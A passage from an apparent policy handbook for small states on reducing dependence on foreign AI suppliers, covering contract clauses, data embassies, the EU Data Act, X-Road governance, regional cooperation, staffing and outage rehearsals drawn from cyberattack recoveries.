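A notice clause sets how far in advance the supplier must warn the customer before ending or changing a service, and a transition clause requires the supplier to keep the service running while the customer moves elsewhere. Both protect against cut-offs and unwelcome changes to a model. The period should match the time the state needs to move, so a state that has not prepared should ask for about six months. Suppliers may charge for a longer period, though it costs them little if they have no plan to withdraw.

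Transition rights have a mixed record when tested. After Broadcom bought VMware, whose software divides one server into many, it stopped selling support for old permanent licences and steered customers towards a more expensive subscription. The Dutch agency that runs the country's motorways and waterways sued for time to switch. In June 2025 a court in The Hague ordered Broadcom to keep supporting the agency for up to two years, with fines of €250,000 a day if it refused. But when the British computing firm 2e2 collapsed in 2013, its administrators asked customers for £4,000 to £40,000 each to keep the data centres running. A transition clause is useful against a solvent company that a court can fine. A Pacific ministry whose contract sends disputes to a court in California has a weaker right, so the choice of court deserves as much attention as the notice period.

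Compensation is a poor substitute for time to respond to a problem. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Estonia learned of it from the researchers rather than from Gemalto, which made the cards. The police sued Gemalto for €152 million, partly over its failure to warn them, and settled in 2021 for €2.2 million.

### Renewal prices

A long fixed price makes a ministry overpay as AI gets cheaper, so a better clause sets the renewal price at last year's rate or the supplier's public list price less an agreed discount, whichever is lower. The invented state pays $100,000 a year for use of its model. Under this clause, that part of its bill would fall to $20,000 without a negotiation if the list price fell by 80%, and would stay at $100,000 if the list price doubled.

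The clause is easy to write, but a supplier that gives its product away in the first year may refuse it, and it is useful to learn this before schools build their lessons around the product. If the supplier agrees, the clause makes it harder to demand later that the state accept new conditions in return for an affordable renewal. AT&T had a written option to renew its VMware support, but had to sue VMware's owner, Broadcom, in 2024 to defend it. They settled within months. AT&T could afford the lawsuit, so its experience is only mildly encouraging for a treasury with two lawyers.

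### Limits on storing and training on state data

A clause on data use should cover training, storage and subcontractors, because a supplier can promise not to train on a ministry's questions and still keep them for years. The clause mainly addresses the risk of observation from abroad. Its main cost is that the state has to pay for business versions, which are more expensive than consumer ones.

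In May 2025 an American judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order applied to ordinary ChatGPT accounts until that September, but not to customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI never stored their conversations. Because a court can override a supplier's promise to delete data later, ministries should ask for no storage at all for sensitive work, and accept that the supplier will then find it harder to investigate misuse.

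Training bans are harder to judge because an outsider can't easily see what data a model was trained on. No public case shows a supplier breaking such a promise to a government, but a breach could go unnoticed.

### Audit rights and source code

An audit clause lets the state, or an expert it appoints, check how the supplier stores data, who has access and what has changed. For an AI service, it should also give the state advance notice of each new model version and the right to keep using a tested one for a while. This is the main contractual protection against steering. The clause must also let national auditors read the contract, which the auditors of Mauritius's camera network could not do.

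Most suppliers offer a certificate from an accounting firm instead of an on-site inspection. Small customers usually have to accept this, but a large customer can get more. In 2018 consultants working for the Dutch justice ministry found that Microsoft's Office software was sending the company data about its users in ways that broke European privacy law. Microsoft changed its terms, and in November 2019 announced that it would offer them to its business customers worldwide, so a ministry in Barbados also gained from an inspection it had not paid for.

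Small states that use the same supplier can save work by sharing reviews. If a full review takes 25 working days, ten states working separately would spend 250 days. If one team did the main review and each state then spent three days checking its own settings, the total would be 55 days. The contract has to allow this, because a confidentiality clause may forbid a state from sharing its findings with the others.

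A state that has an application's source code, the text programmers write and edit, can hire someone else to fix or change the application. Some suppliers will agree only to escrow, in which a neutral company keeps the code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or abandons the product. Escrow costs perhaps a few thousand dollars a year, plus the cost of regularly checking that the code still produces a working program. It suits a customs or benefits application but is nearly useless for a closed AI model, because the maker is very unlikely to deposit the trained parameters and a small state would lack the machines to run the largest models anyway. No public example exists of a government reviving an AI service from escrow. With an open-weight model or an open-source application, the state has its own copy from the first day, so there is no dispute over whether the conditions for release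 have been met.

### Why no clause binds the supplier's government

A contract binds only those who sign it, so a supplier must still obey its own government, whatever it has promised customers abroad. Standard terms usually excuse failures caused by government orders, which is why customers generally had no claim when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

A contract can still require a supplier under such an order to tell the ministry at once, move it to an unaffected model at no extra charge, hand over its data and release it from any minimum payment. Anthropic's older models kept running that June, so a ministry with the right to switch to one could have continued most of its office work.

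Only a promise from the supplier's government would limit its orders to restrict access. A state-to-state access guarantee could list the ministries and functions it covers, promise 90 days' notice of any restriction, exempt models already in use and name an office to hear appeals. American export rules allow some sales to the agencies of listed friendly governments without a licence, but the Commerce Department can suspend that exception without notice. A treaty would be harder to withdraw, but no small state has announced one for its AI services.

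The best precedent for such a guarantee comes from nuclear fuel, and it is discouraging. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium to India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress overrode the guarantee by barring fuel exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. American supplies ended around 1980. The agreement did give India a basis for demanding an alternative, which customers of Fable 5 did not have, and in 1982 the United States accepted that France would supply the fuel.

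Other countries later backed a physical reserve of low-enriched uranium, which the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply fails. The reserve holds up to 90 tonnes, and no member has had to draw on it. The nearest AI equivalent would be a capable open-weight model on machines that several states own, ready for any member that loses its supplier. It could not replace the newest models, but governments could use it to draft letters and answer citizens' questions without permission from the United States or China.

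To get a guarantee, a small state would need to spend time on diplomacy and probably make concessions, such as limits on Chinese equipment. Officials should prefer an exact promise about named services to a general one about partnership, because the American defence agreement with Iceland remained in force even after the troops left.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

A state can also keep copies of its data and systems in a data embassy, a set of servers in another country that remains under the state's own jurisdiction. Estonia, which has about 1.4 million people and borders Russia, has more reason than most to want one. Many of its registers exist only in digital form, and a wave of cyberattacks in 2007 disrupted its banks, newspapers and government websites. In 2014 it worked with Microsoft to test whether the president's website and the State Gazette, which publishes the country's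 laws, could run from a commercial cloud.

Estonia wanted a government to host the registers themselves. The prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement in June 2017, and Estonia installed its equipment in a Luxembourg government data centre at Betzdorf. The international convention on diplomatic relations protects embassies, but it was unclear whether it covered a room of servers, so the agreement grants similar protection directly. Luxembourg's authorities may not search or seize the equipment or the data, and may not enter the room without Estonia's consent.

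Estonia chose ten sets of records for the site: the registers of population, businesses, land, identity documents, taxpayers and pension insurance, the land cadastre, the court file system, the treasury's accounts and the State Gazette. These would let a government that had lost its buildings still show who its citizens are, what they own and what the law is. Estonia has to update the copies constantly and pay for the space, the equipment and the staff who maintain it.

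Data embassies are in routine use, but as far as is publicly known, Estonia has never had to run its government from the one in Luxembourg. In August 2022, after it removed a Soviet tank monument, it fought off what officials called the heaviest cyberattacks since 2007 while running its systems from within the country. Nobody has tested the data embassy's legal immunity in court either, for example through a creditor trying to seize the servers.

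Ukraine has tested the simpler idea of keeping copies abroad. In February 2022, a week before the Russian invasion, its parliament changed the law to let government data leave the country. Officials then moved registers to foreign clouds run mostly by American companies. A missile hit a government data centre early in the war, but the state kept its records. Ukraine is a large country, and it relied on the goodwill of companies whose governments supported it, so its experience is evidence for keeping copies abroad but not for the special legal status that Estonia negotiated.

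A data embassy protects a state's records against invasion, disaster and seizure at home, but the registers in Luxembourg would not help a ministry whose AI supplier had cut it off. A state could add its test cases and a small downloaded model to the site for little money, though it would still need a machine there that could run the model.

### The Caribbean data embassies initiative

Caribbean states want copies of their data abroad mainly because of hurricanes. In 2017, Hurricane Maria did damage in Dominica worth more than twice the country's yearly output. The University of the West Indies (The UWI, 2026) reports that ECLAC, the UN regional commission, presented its Caribbean Data Embassies Initiative to more than 30 officials from 14 countries at a training school in Kingston in the summer of 2026. The university lists the initiative among ECLAC's ongoing data resilience projects but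 gives no host country, budget or opening date, so a government should treat it as a proposal.

The value of such a scheme depends on the host. A neighbour is cheap and shares the same legal tradition, but one storm can hit both islands, and they may depend on the same undersea cable. The Caribbean AI Task Force, which the region's telecommunications ministers set up, warned in its *Interim Report* (2025) that most internet traffic between the islands already passes through other countries. A host outside the hurricane belt would be safer, and one agreement open to several islands would save each from negotiating its own. Data protection law is another obstacle, because a host and its guests need compatible rules on who may see the files.

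### The EU Data Act and open standards

Some small states have a law that provides some of the protections they would otherwise need to write into the contract. The European Union's Data Act, whose switching rules took effect on 12 September 2025, covers cloud and similar services. A supplier can require at most two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, though it can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer may extend the period once, for example if a ministry needs to run both systems for three months. Afterwards the data must stay available for at least another 30 days.

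Until 12 January 2027, suppliers may charge only their own costs for a switch, and from that date they may charge nothing. These limits apply to fees for moving the data out but not to early-termination penalties, so a ministry that signs a three-year minimum can still face a large bill. The state also has to pay for its own retraining and re-testing.

The rules apply to services for customers in the European Union, wherever the supplier is based, so Malta, Estonia, Cyprus and Luxembourg can rely on them. Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the wider European Economic Area, where such rules bind only after the parties add them to their agreement, so their officials need to check whether this has happened. Caribbean and Pacific states have no rights under the rules.

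Small states outside the EU have still benefited from the Data Act. While Europe was preparing to ban exit fees, Google, Amazon and Microsoft dropped theirs worldwide in early 2024 for customers leaving their clouds. These states can also copy the Act's time limits into their own contracts, and a supplier will find it awkward to call the limits impossible when it has to meet them in the EU.

The Act fits AI services imperfectly. A ministry can take its inputs and outputs when it changes supplier, but the supplier may withhold anything covered by its own intellectual property or trade secrets. It is unclear whether that includes a model the supplier has adjusted on the ministry's records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed looser rules for some custom-made services under older contracts. No public body has publicly used the switching rules against an unwilling AI supplier, so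 the only evidence so far comes from routine use.

Open standards make it easier to leave a supplier, and they do so without legislation. An open standard is a published description of how systems exchange data, and anyone can build to it. If the state's registers and the AI service both follow the same standard, most of the work of linking them survives a change of supplier. Following a standard takes some early effort and occasionally means giving up a feature that only the supplier's own interface offers. Estonia has the longest experience of any small state with this approach.

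### How Estonia, Finland and Iceland govern X-Road

X-Road is software that lets government databases exchange records directly, over encrypted and signed connections, without copying everything into one central store. Estonia has used it since 2001, and roughly a thousand Estonian institutions exchange data through it. Estonia's economy ministry estimates that X-Road saved 1,885 years of working time in one year. The estimate is simplified, and it comes from a report in which the ministry justifies its own membership, *Liikmeõiguste teostamise aruanne* (Majandus- ja Kommunikatsiooniministeerium, 2024).

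In 2017 Estonia and Finland founded the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS), a non-profit association in Tallinn, to maintain the code together. Iceland became a partner in 2018 and a full member on 1 June 2021. Each country runs its own installation and keeps its own data, but they share software development, which has the largest fixed cost.

Estonia pays a membership fee of €850,000 a year, or about 62 cents per resident. The same fee would cost Iceland about €2.20 per resident, or about €6.50 if it had to cover three such fees alone. These fees do not include the cost of running the system at home.

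NIIS's *Articles of Association of the MTÜ Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions* give each member one vote, so Iceland has a third of the votes with about 5% of the three countries' population. A simple majority of the members present sets the fee, budget and strategy and appoints the management board. Any two members can therefore outvote the third, whatever their size. A majority can also impose obligations on members, a power that a very small state should examine closely before it joins a pool with similar rules.

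Iceland is stronger when the members want to change the rules. An amendment to the articles needs the votes of more than two-thirds of the members present. Two out of three is not enough, so Iceland can block an amendment by attending and voting against it. If it stays away, the other two can pass most amendments, though changing the association's aim always needs all three members.

A member that loses a vote can leave with six months' notice. The members settle each year's proposed fee by 15 February of the year before, so a country that cannot accept an increase has until the end of June to give notice and avoid it. It gets no refund of fees already paid. In their *Adherence Agreement* (2021), Finland, Estonia and Iceland agreed to settle disputes over Iceland's accession by negotiation, then by arbitration in Helsinki under Finnish law. No dispute among them has become public, so these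 rules are untested.

Iceland's rights to the X-Road code protect it more than its vote does. X-Road carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it free of charge, and Estonia's Information System Authority owns the trademark, according to Interoperable Europe, an EU site for public-sector software. If Iceland left, it could keep running and changing the software but might have to rename it. It would lose the shared developers and member support, and would have to hire replacements.

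Iceland's day-to-day influence is harder to measure. Digital Iceland's *Iceland attends NIIS meeting in Tallin* (2025) mentions two Icelandic seats on the "board", but NIIS's management board has only one member, the institute's chief executive. Going by the lists in NIIS's *General Meeting*, the two seats are probably Iceland's places in the general meeting, where members vote, and in an advisory group that cannot make decisions. Digital Iceland's chief executive, chief data officer and security and cloud officer all travelled to the Tallinn meeting. This suggests that Iceland takes its role seriously, and also that a seat can take up a lot of senior staff time in a small office.

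Members are most likely to disagree over development priorities. Estonia and Finland, for example, have connected their systems so that records pass between them automatically, and Iceland may care less about improving that link. Smaller governments have less say. The Faroe Islands and Åland, each with well under 60,000 people, are associate members of NIIS, while the strategic and contributing members set development priorities, according to the institute's own description.

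X-Road contains no AI, and its ownership arrangement would cover only some layers of an AI service. Three governments could own an application, its test cases and its links to registers in the same way, but they would have no vote on a foreign company's model, and their joint office could still be cut off like any other customer.

### Joint rules and joint bargaining

Small states that do not want to own software jointly can still agree on what they will accept from suppliers. Their governments have published a lot on this since 2024, nearly all of it advisory.

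The free *AI Playbook for Small States* shows officials how other small states have found money, skills and data for AI. It creates no fund, model contract or joint negotiator, so it cannot change what a supplier offers.

The Caribbean AI Task Force finished its work in July 2026. Its 36 members, who served in their own capacity, included government nominees from seven countries, academics, regional officials and a vice president of IBM. Its *Final Report* (2026) recommends open standards over proprietary lock-in wherever feasible, minimum regional standards for buying public-sector AI, and basic commitments from vendors on transparency and audits. Governments would start with low-risk uses, such as citizen information, and share what they learn. Shared standards like these would address lock-in, observation and steering together, and no island would have to draft its own.

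The Task Force expressly left out a costed plan. It also became more cautious over its year of work. In the interim version it proposed regional data centres and high-performance computing, but in the final version it asks regional institutions to explore whether shared computing is feasible. In the final version it also prefers strengthening an existing regional body to creating a new one, which is consistent with what happened to the Eastern Caribbean's e-government unit.

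No government has adopted these standards. A council of ministers of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) has recognised the Task Force's work as important but has not agreed to its proposals. *Caribbean AI Taskforce Final Report on AI Harmonization*, by the Task Force's chair, Ramlal, lists ten other blocs and groups that have some joint text on AI, from the EU's binding law to voluntary principles, but none for CARICOM. At the launch, the deputy head of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union asked for commitments that were "time-bound, fundable and measurable" (The UWI, 2026).

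Data protection law is also weak in much of CARICOM. Eleven of its fifteen members have passed data protection acts, but only the Bahamas, Barbados and Jamaica have both a law in force and a working commissioner. Dominica has no such act, and St Vincent has never brought its 2003 Privacy Act into force. Both countries were buying digital identity systems with World Bank credits in 2025. The contract may be the only enforceable limit there on what a supplier does with residents' data.

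Pacific governments have adopted a common set of digital and AI principles. The region's technology ministers endorsed them in July 2026, according to FBC News' *Pacific AI principles endorsed* (2026). Foreign ministers backed them in August, and the leaders of the Pacific Islands Forum then endorsed them in Palau, Ligaiula (2026) reports. The principles call for human oversight, accountability, more Pacific skills and protection of Pacific languages. They do not bind suppliers or set terms for contracts.

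Detailed rules are still a proposal. The leaders want to consider a regional governance framework in 2027, and the foreign ministers expect officials to test and adapt the principles first, according to PINA (2026), the Pacific's regional news agency. The Forum has 18 members (Devpolicy, *Affirmed, noted, endorsed*), including Australia and New Zealand, which also pay for many of the islands' digital systems. Their membership could bring money and expertise to the framework, but it may also make the island members slower to write strict terms for donor platforms.

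Eight Pacific states raised their income from tuna fishing by setting joint terms. They control some of the world's richest fishing grounds and sell foreign fleets access by the day. They agreed on a common minimum price, which reached $8,000 a day, and their yearly income from access rose from about $60 million in 2010 to about $500 million by the end of the decade. They succeeded because the fleets needed their waters and no member undercut the rest. Buyers of AI have no such scarce resource, and Caribbean treasuries still complained of weak bargaining power after joint talks over SmartStream licences. Buyers could realistically agree on a short list of terms that all members refuse to sign without, such as monthly exports, no storage of sensitive questions and a stated renewal price. These terms cost a supplier little, and a common list spares it from negotiating ten versions.

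### How far the evidence supports each safeguard

The grades in the table describe how a safeguard has fared, mostly in cases that did not involve AI or small states.

| Safeguard | Protects mainly against | Strongest evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular copies on the state's own machines | Cut-off, lock-in | Health ministries kept their records in the 2025 aid freeze | Held in a real shock |
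| Notice and transition period | Cut-off, lock-in | A Dutch court enforced support; 2e2's customers had to pay | Mixed in real shocks |
| Stated renewal price | Price rises, new conditions | AT&T sued over its renewal option and settled | One dispute, unclear result |
| No storage of questions | Observation | The 2025 order to OpenAI did not reach customers with this term | Held in a real shock |
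| Ban on training | Observation | Breaches would be hard to see | Not tested |
| Audit rights | Observation, steering | A Dutch review led Microsoft to change its terms | Worked in routine use, for a large customer |
| Source-code escrow | Supplier's failure | No public case for a government AI service | Not tested |
| State-to-state guarantee | Cut-off, conditions | The American promise of fuel to India gave way to a later law | Not tested for AI |
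| Copies held abroad | Disaster, invasion | Ukraine kept its registers in 2022 | Held in a real shock |
| Legal immunity of a data embassy | Seizure or search by the host | Estonia's site in Luxembourg | Not tested |
| EU Data Act | Lock-in | In force since September 2025 | Routine use |
| Open standards | Lock-in | X-Road in Estonia since 2001 | Routine use |
| Joint ownership of software | Steering, lock-in | The X-Road institute since 2017, with no public dispute | Routine use |
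| Joint purchasing standards | Lock-in, observation, steering | Proposed in the Caribbean; principles only in the Pacific | Not tested |

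## Training staff and rehearsing the loss of the service

A monthly copy of the state's data and a right to switch models help only if somebody in the ministry can restore the data and somebody can test the replacement model. Most small states will never employ a full AI team, but they can decide which skills are essential and occasionally check that the people who have them could cope if the service stopped.

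### Skills to keep and skills to share

Governments can decide which checks to share by asking whether a mistake would be the same in each country. A security hole in a supplier's software is the same in every country that uses it, so one team can look for it on behalf of ten governments. Whether an answer about the pension age is wrong depends on national law, so only that country's officials are likely to notice the mistake.

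The state's own staff therefore have to do the testing on national cases. They also have to handle data stewardship, which means knowing which registers feed which service, issuing the access keys and checking the monthly copies. A consultant can draft a tender, but the state's own staff should decide whether to reject a bid or leave a supplier. Incident response needs local staff because it has to be fast. Foreign specialists can fly in to rebuild a network, but on the first morning a local official has to decide to use the fallback and tell the other ministries.

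States can share or hire most of the rest, including overnight security monitoring, technical reviews of suppliers, contract drafting, programming, and adapting a model to a local language.

### A staffing plan with deputies

Suppose the invented state of 100,000 people employs 3,000 officials, 500 of whom use its AI service. The figures in this plan are also invented, and a government should replace them with its own after keeping time sheets for a year.

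| Post | Main work | Days a year | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract manager | Tenders, bills, renewal terms, the estimate of the cost of leaving | 100 | The finance officer who pays the bills |
| Test lead | National test cases, retests after each update | 140 | A senior benefits caseworker |
| Data steward | List of data uses, access keys, monthly copies | 80 | A records officer at the population register |
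| Incident lead | Fallbacks, contact lists, faults, rehearsals | 80 | A network administrator |

The four posts take 400 days a year, equivalent to two full-time jobs of 200 days each. If each deputy does the job for 20 days a year, the total rises to 480 days, less than one-thousandth of the administration's working time. This total excludes the regulator's technical officer, whose post is separate because she would otherwise review her own work.

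Doing the lead's job for 20 working days a year, for example while the lead is on leave, matters more than holding the title of deputy. The deputy also needs a working login and the authority to sign.

A smaller administration may not find eight suitable people. Four people can each lead one post and act as deputy for another. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. Without deputies, the chance that at least one post loses everyone who knows it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With eight people, so that each post has its own deputy, it falls to 15%. With four people covering for each other in a ring it is 13%, although the deputy has to do two jobs when a lead leaves. These figures assume that people leave independently. A bank or a foreign employer may hire two of them in the same month, so the real risk is higher.

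### Trained people leave

In August 2024 Sitiveni Rabuka, Fiji's prime minister and minister for the civil service, said that the loss of skilled people had left many vacancies in most specialised agencies. Chand (2024) reports that he defended a pay rise partly to keep staff, and said that those who remained sometimes took on extra work. In December 2023 an official responsible for Fiji's public works and weather services told FBC News (2023) that offers from abroad and from private firms were drawing specialists away. When the public service commissions of Fiji and Samoa met to discuss the problem, they listed auditors and finance officers among the departing professionals, according to FBC News. A government needs such people to check a supplier's bills. Tonga's government also reports high turnover in its public service, according to Matangi Tonga.

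None of these accounts gives a departure rate or the number of leavers who had recently been trained at public expense. A state can easily collect both figures for its own few posts.

Training can speed up departures, because a certificate in a global company's cloud service is as useful in Auckland as in Apia. Knowledge of Samoa's own test cases is useful mainly in Samoa, so a ministry that wants to keep people longer could start by training them on its own systems. Trainees will find that less attractive, though, and a ministry that offers no portable skills may struggle to recruit. Some governments instead require trainees to stay for a set time or repay the cost, which delays departures and may put off good applicants. The cheapest protection is to train two people at once and have them write down what they do. A former official who has moved to Brisbane might also agree to answer questions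 by phone for a small yearly fee.

### Short courses, advisers, shared posts and regional teams

From February to June 2025, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) ran AI for SIDS 2.0, four online sessions for the Caribbean's small island states. UNDP (2025) says the sessions were meant to help government officials explore what AI could do for development and public services, and that they drew more than 1,200 registrants from more than 20 countries.

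That total of 1,200 counts registrations, so if the same people signed up for every session, the series reached about 300 people. Some who registered presumably did not attend, and those who did included students and members of civil society groups as well as officials. UNDP has published no measure of what participants could do afterwards. The series may well have met its modest aim, since a permanent secretary who has heard how chatbots go wrong asks better questions, but the total is not a count of staff who could run a system. UNDP's later training for staff of the CARICOM Secretariat is to start with an assessment of what they already know, which would at least make it possible to measure their progress.

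Standards Australia's *Responsible Adoption of AI in the Pacific* project runs from June 2026 to 31 March 2027 in Fiji, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Tonga and Vanuatu, with support from Australia's foreign ministry. The project team will assess each government's readiness for AI, write a guidance paper for each country, produce tools for buying and risk management, and test them with officials in workshops.

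Repeating the starting assessment in March 2028, a year after the project ends, would show the governments whether the project had any lasting effect. Readiness scores can rise just because officials have learned the vocabulary, so the second round should also record events, such as how many AI purchases used the project's buying template, how many suppliers accepted its terms, and how many workshop participants still worked for the government.

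Resident advisers, who spend a year or more inside a ministry, have been in use for longer. In 1993 the economist Elliot Berg reviewed technical assistance in Africa for UNDP and found that foreign experts paired with local counterparts usually got the immediate work done but did little to strengthen the institution. The adviser is often busy, and the counterpart often leaves or never arrives. An adviser can still be good value for a one-off task, such as a first tender, if the ministry would otherwise sign a bad contract.

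The closest evidence on shared staff comes from government auditing. Kiribati and Tuvalu had fallen behind on auditing their public accounts, largely because of staffing problems, according to CAROSAI's *Regional Collaboration to Close the Accountability Gap* (2017). The Pacific Association of Supreme Audit Institutions (PASAI), which represents the region's government audit offices, set up a programme to support its smaller members. PASAI's *Co-operative Financial Audits including SAS programme* describes its goals as bringing the accounts up to date and training the auditors. Kiribati caught up with its whole-of-government audits, and Tuvalu audited every statement its government had submitted, according to INTOSAI Journal's *The Cooperation's Work to Unite Donors, SAIs Leads to Success*.

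Itsimaera and Feiloaki, in *SAI insights*, describe similar help in Nauru, where auditors from three other Pacific offices worked beside Nauru's own staff on the government's accounts for 2015–16. The method is still in use. From 30 November to 4 December 2026, 14 senior auditors from five countries met in Port Moresby to compile the results of payroll audits, according to PASAI's *Pacific Island auditors gather in Papua New Guinea to compile results* (2026).

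A finished audit is much better evidence than an attendance list, although these accounts come from the auditors' own organisations. The gains may also need constant support. UNDP's *Pacific Supreme Audit Institutions* reports that a later survey of Pacific audit offices found serious backlogs and little progress on financial audits. The survey covered the wider region, so it does not show that Kiribati slipped back. It recommended more twinning and mentoring between experienced and less experienced offices.

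The Pacific does not yet have a shared pool of AI advisers. *Bridging the divide* (David Hua and Peter Brimble, Devpolicy Blog, 2025) describes support for responsible AI across the region as limited and mostly one-off, and backs a permanent technical assistance facility. Brimble chairs the institute that proposed the facility, but the long life of CARTAC, the Caribbean's shared pool of finance advisers, supports the idea. Donors would have to change their habits to fund it. People who work on Pacific systems told the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) that donors tend to pay lump sums for equipment, some of it too complex or the wrong size for the islands.

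Based on this evidence, a small state should use short courses to inform senior officials and people who will only use the service. For the eight people in the staffing plan, it should look for a regional team that works with them on a real task, such as testing a model on the state's own cases. A post shared by two or three states looks promising for technical reviews, but nobody has published results from a shared post for AI.

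### Measuring capacity separately from dependence

A ministry can measure its capacity by timing its staff on a task. Someone from outside the ministry should do the timing, and the deputy should do the task without anyone calling the supplier.

| Task | Example of a pass | Sign of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Change a setting, such as how long the service stores conversations | Within an hour | Only the supplier can change it |
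| Detect a drop in quality | Within a week of a secret switch to a weaker model | Staff learn of it from complaints |
| Restore a backup | Last month's copy opens on the state's own machine within a day | Only the supplier's software can read the file |
| Move one service to another model | Within two weeks, scoring within five points of the old model on national cases | A contractor has to rewrite the links |

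The second task is possible only with enough test cases. Suppose the model normally gets 90% of cases right and an update cuts this to 80%. The test lead sets an alarm that chance alone would trigger about once in 40 tests. The alarm would catch the drop little more than half the time with 50 cases, and about 98% of the time with 200. At ten minutes a case, 200 cases take about 33 hours, so testing six updates a year would take the test lead about 25 working days.

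A ministry whose staff pass all four tasks can still depend heavily on one supplier if no other model writes good Tuvaluan. Another ministry may have two suppliers under contract but nobody able to move work between them. Officials should therefore report both the number of tasks staff passed and the number of tested alternatives.

### How long real recoveries took

On 18 April 2022 the finance ministry of Costa Rica, a country of about five million people, shut down the national tax and customs systems after the Conti criminal group broke into its network. The long outage that followed is one of the best documented in any small country. The customs service had a contingency plan, but The Mover's *Customs processes interrupted in Costa Rica* (2022) reported on 20 April that the plan covered only exports.

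Customs introduced a manual import form after ten days, and it took a lot of paperwork and many days to process, a security company manager said in an article republished by QCostarica. Estimates of the losses to trade ranged from $38 million a day to $125 million over two days. Officials improvised other measures as problems appeared, such as letting some controls wait until after goods had moved and sending containers from the crowded port of Caldera straight to temporary yards, according to Aduana News. The customs directorate also issued circulars on each kind of movement, and the law firm BLP Legal advised traders to keep every document in case of disputes.

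The government also paid salaries from old payrolls, and the education ministry estimated that 16,000 of its workers received the wrong amount, including 3,000 who received nothing. Teachers marched, and the constitutional court ordered the government to correct the payments within a month.

The tax system returned on 13 June. EY's *Costa Rica reopens Customs Information System* (2022) reports that the customs system came back on 24 June, 67 days after the shutdown, with mandatory rules for moving declarations off the temporary system. A computer lawyer quoted by QCostarica criticised the ministry for having no continuity plans. A plan that covers exports but not imports may be worse than it looks, because it can lead officials to believe they are ready.

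A second group, Hive, attacked Costa Rica's public health system on 31 May. *Ataque cibernético al Hospital Ciudad Neily, Caja Costarricense Seguro Social, acciones realizadas* (Leandro Ulloa, 2023) is a first-hand account of the attack at one hospital with 77 beds and about 567 staff. The attack damaged nine of the hospital's ten servers and 120 of its 315 computers and other devices. Doctors wrote notes by hand, the laboratory processed and reported tests manually, and the pharmacy filled prescriptions the next day. Managers used WhatsApp because email was down. Staff took down patients' details and phoned them with appointments once the booking system was working again.

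In June the hospital made sure it could pay its staff and got the laboratory system working again. In July it reset everyone's passwords and restored the pharmacy's labels and stock list. By the end of August, three months after the attack, the patient record, laboratory and pharmacy systems were back, but many others were not. The health system had a digital backup for its patient records but had to switch that off too as a precaution, which shows that a fallback on the same network as the main service can fail at the same time.

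Every infected device at the hospital either lacked a protective program or had an outdated version of it. The health system had been installing the program since the April attacks but ran out of time to finish.

Bermuda, a British territory of about 64,000 people, had a similar gap. A cyberattack on its government on 20 September 2023 disrupted payments, courts and customs, while police and emergency lines continued in a limited, manual form, according to the Government of Bermuda's *Government Reflects on First Anniversary of Cyber Attack*. The Royal Gazette's *Bermuda IT systems still affected by hack ten weeks on* (2023) reported that some problems, mostly with email, remained after ten weeks. A parliamentary committee concluded in July 2026 that the government had received an assessment of critical risk that May but had not put key controls fully into operation, according to Bernews'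 *Committee Releases Report Into Cyber Attack* (2026).

The committee found that Bermuda had budgeted about $4.4 million for the incident, roughly $69 per resident, and suspected that some of it was spent on a ransom. Based on comparisons with attacks elsewhere, it estimated that rebuilding without backups or original software would have cost $25 million to $70 million. Even the lower figure is more than five times the budgeted amount.

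Others have had shorter or less complete disruptions. The Record reports that Curaçao's tax office lost customer support and some internal processes for weeks in 2025 and brought in experts from the Netherlands. RNZ's *Little progress in Tonga battle to overcome cyber breach* (2025) reports that Tongan hospital staff still relied on handwritten notes three weeks after a June 2025 attack on the country's health information system.

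These were attacks, like the one in Vanuatu in 2022, and a supplier's cut-off would differ in two ways. It would leave the state's own network and files intact, so a prepared ministry could start its fallback the same day. But a withdrawn model may never return, whereas the owner of a damaged system can usually rebuild it. In all of these places people went back to paper, and the public accounts give almost no figures for errors or backlog, which a rehearsal can measure.

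### How to run a rehearsal

1. Choose one service. Start with something harmless, such as the translation of routine notices, and reach customs or benefits by the third or fourth attempt.
2. Write down how long the fallback should take to start, how many errors are acceptable and who can stop the rehearsal if a citizen is about to suffer harm.
3. Switch off the foreign model for one office. If all requests pass through a single connecting program, a programmer can block them there in minutes.
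4. Run the fallback, whether that is a second supplier, an open-weight model on the state's own machine, or paper.
5. Record the time until staff finish the first case, the time per case, the errors in a random sample and the backlog at the end of each day.
6. Reconnect the service, enter the paper cases into it, and time that too.
7. Fix the worst fault, put a name and date on the next one, and repeat the exercise within a year.

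Two days is a sensible minimum for rehearsing the loss of any service with a queue. An hour-long rehearsal tests whether the fallback starts, but the backlog and the work of re-entering paper records appear only later. After the first round, the organiser should stop announcing the exact start time and should sometimes send the lead home so that the deputy has to manage.

Customs services have already worked out some of the details. In Britain, exporters who want to send goods in transit from their own premises during a system failure need authorisation and special stamps beforehand, according to *September 2025 business continuity procedures for transit update* (2025). Spanish officials must complete under the fallback any movement that began under it, and keep it separate from electronic movements, to prevent two records of the same cargo (Agencia Tributaria's *Traffic Manual*). Fallback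 plans can also go out of date. Britain stopped accepting its old paper form for transit in January 2025 (*January 2025 — NCTS Phase 5*, 2025), so a trader who had only the old forms would have had no valid fallback.

Vanuatu offers a cheap model for a small service. Its customs officers use the ASYCUDA system, and cargo handlers may not release goods without a document that the system prints. In 2018 the project team wrote the customs service's first continuity plan, printed manual forms for a little over 300,000 vatu (about $2,700) and briefed officers and brokers in both main ports, according to Vanuatu Customs' *Customs implements its first ever business continuity plan*. A briefing doesn't test whether people can work with the forms, so the next step would be to clear a day's cargo with them.

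### An 18-day loss at customs

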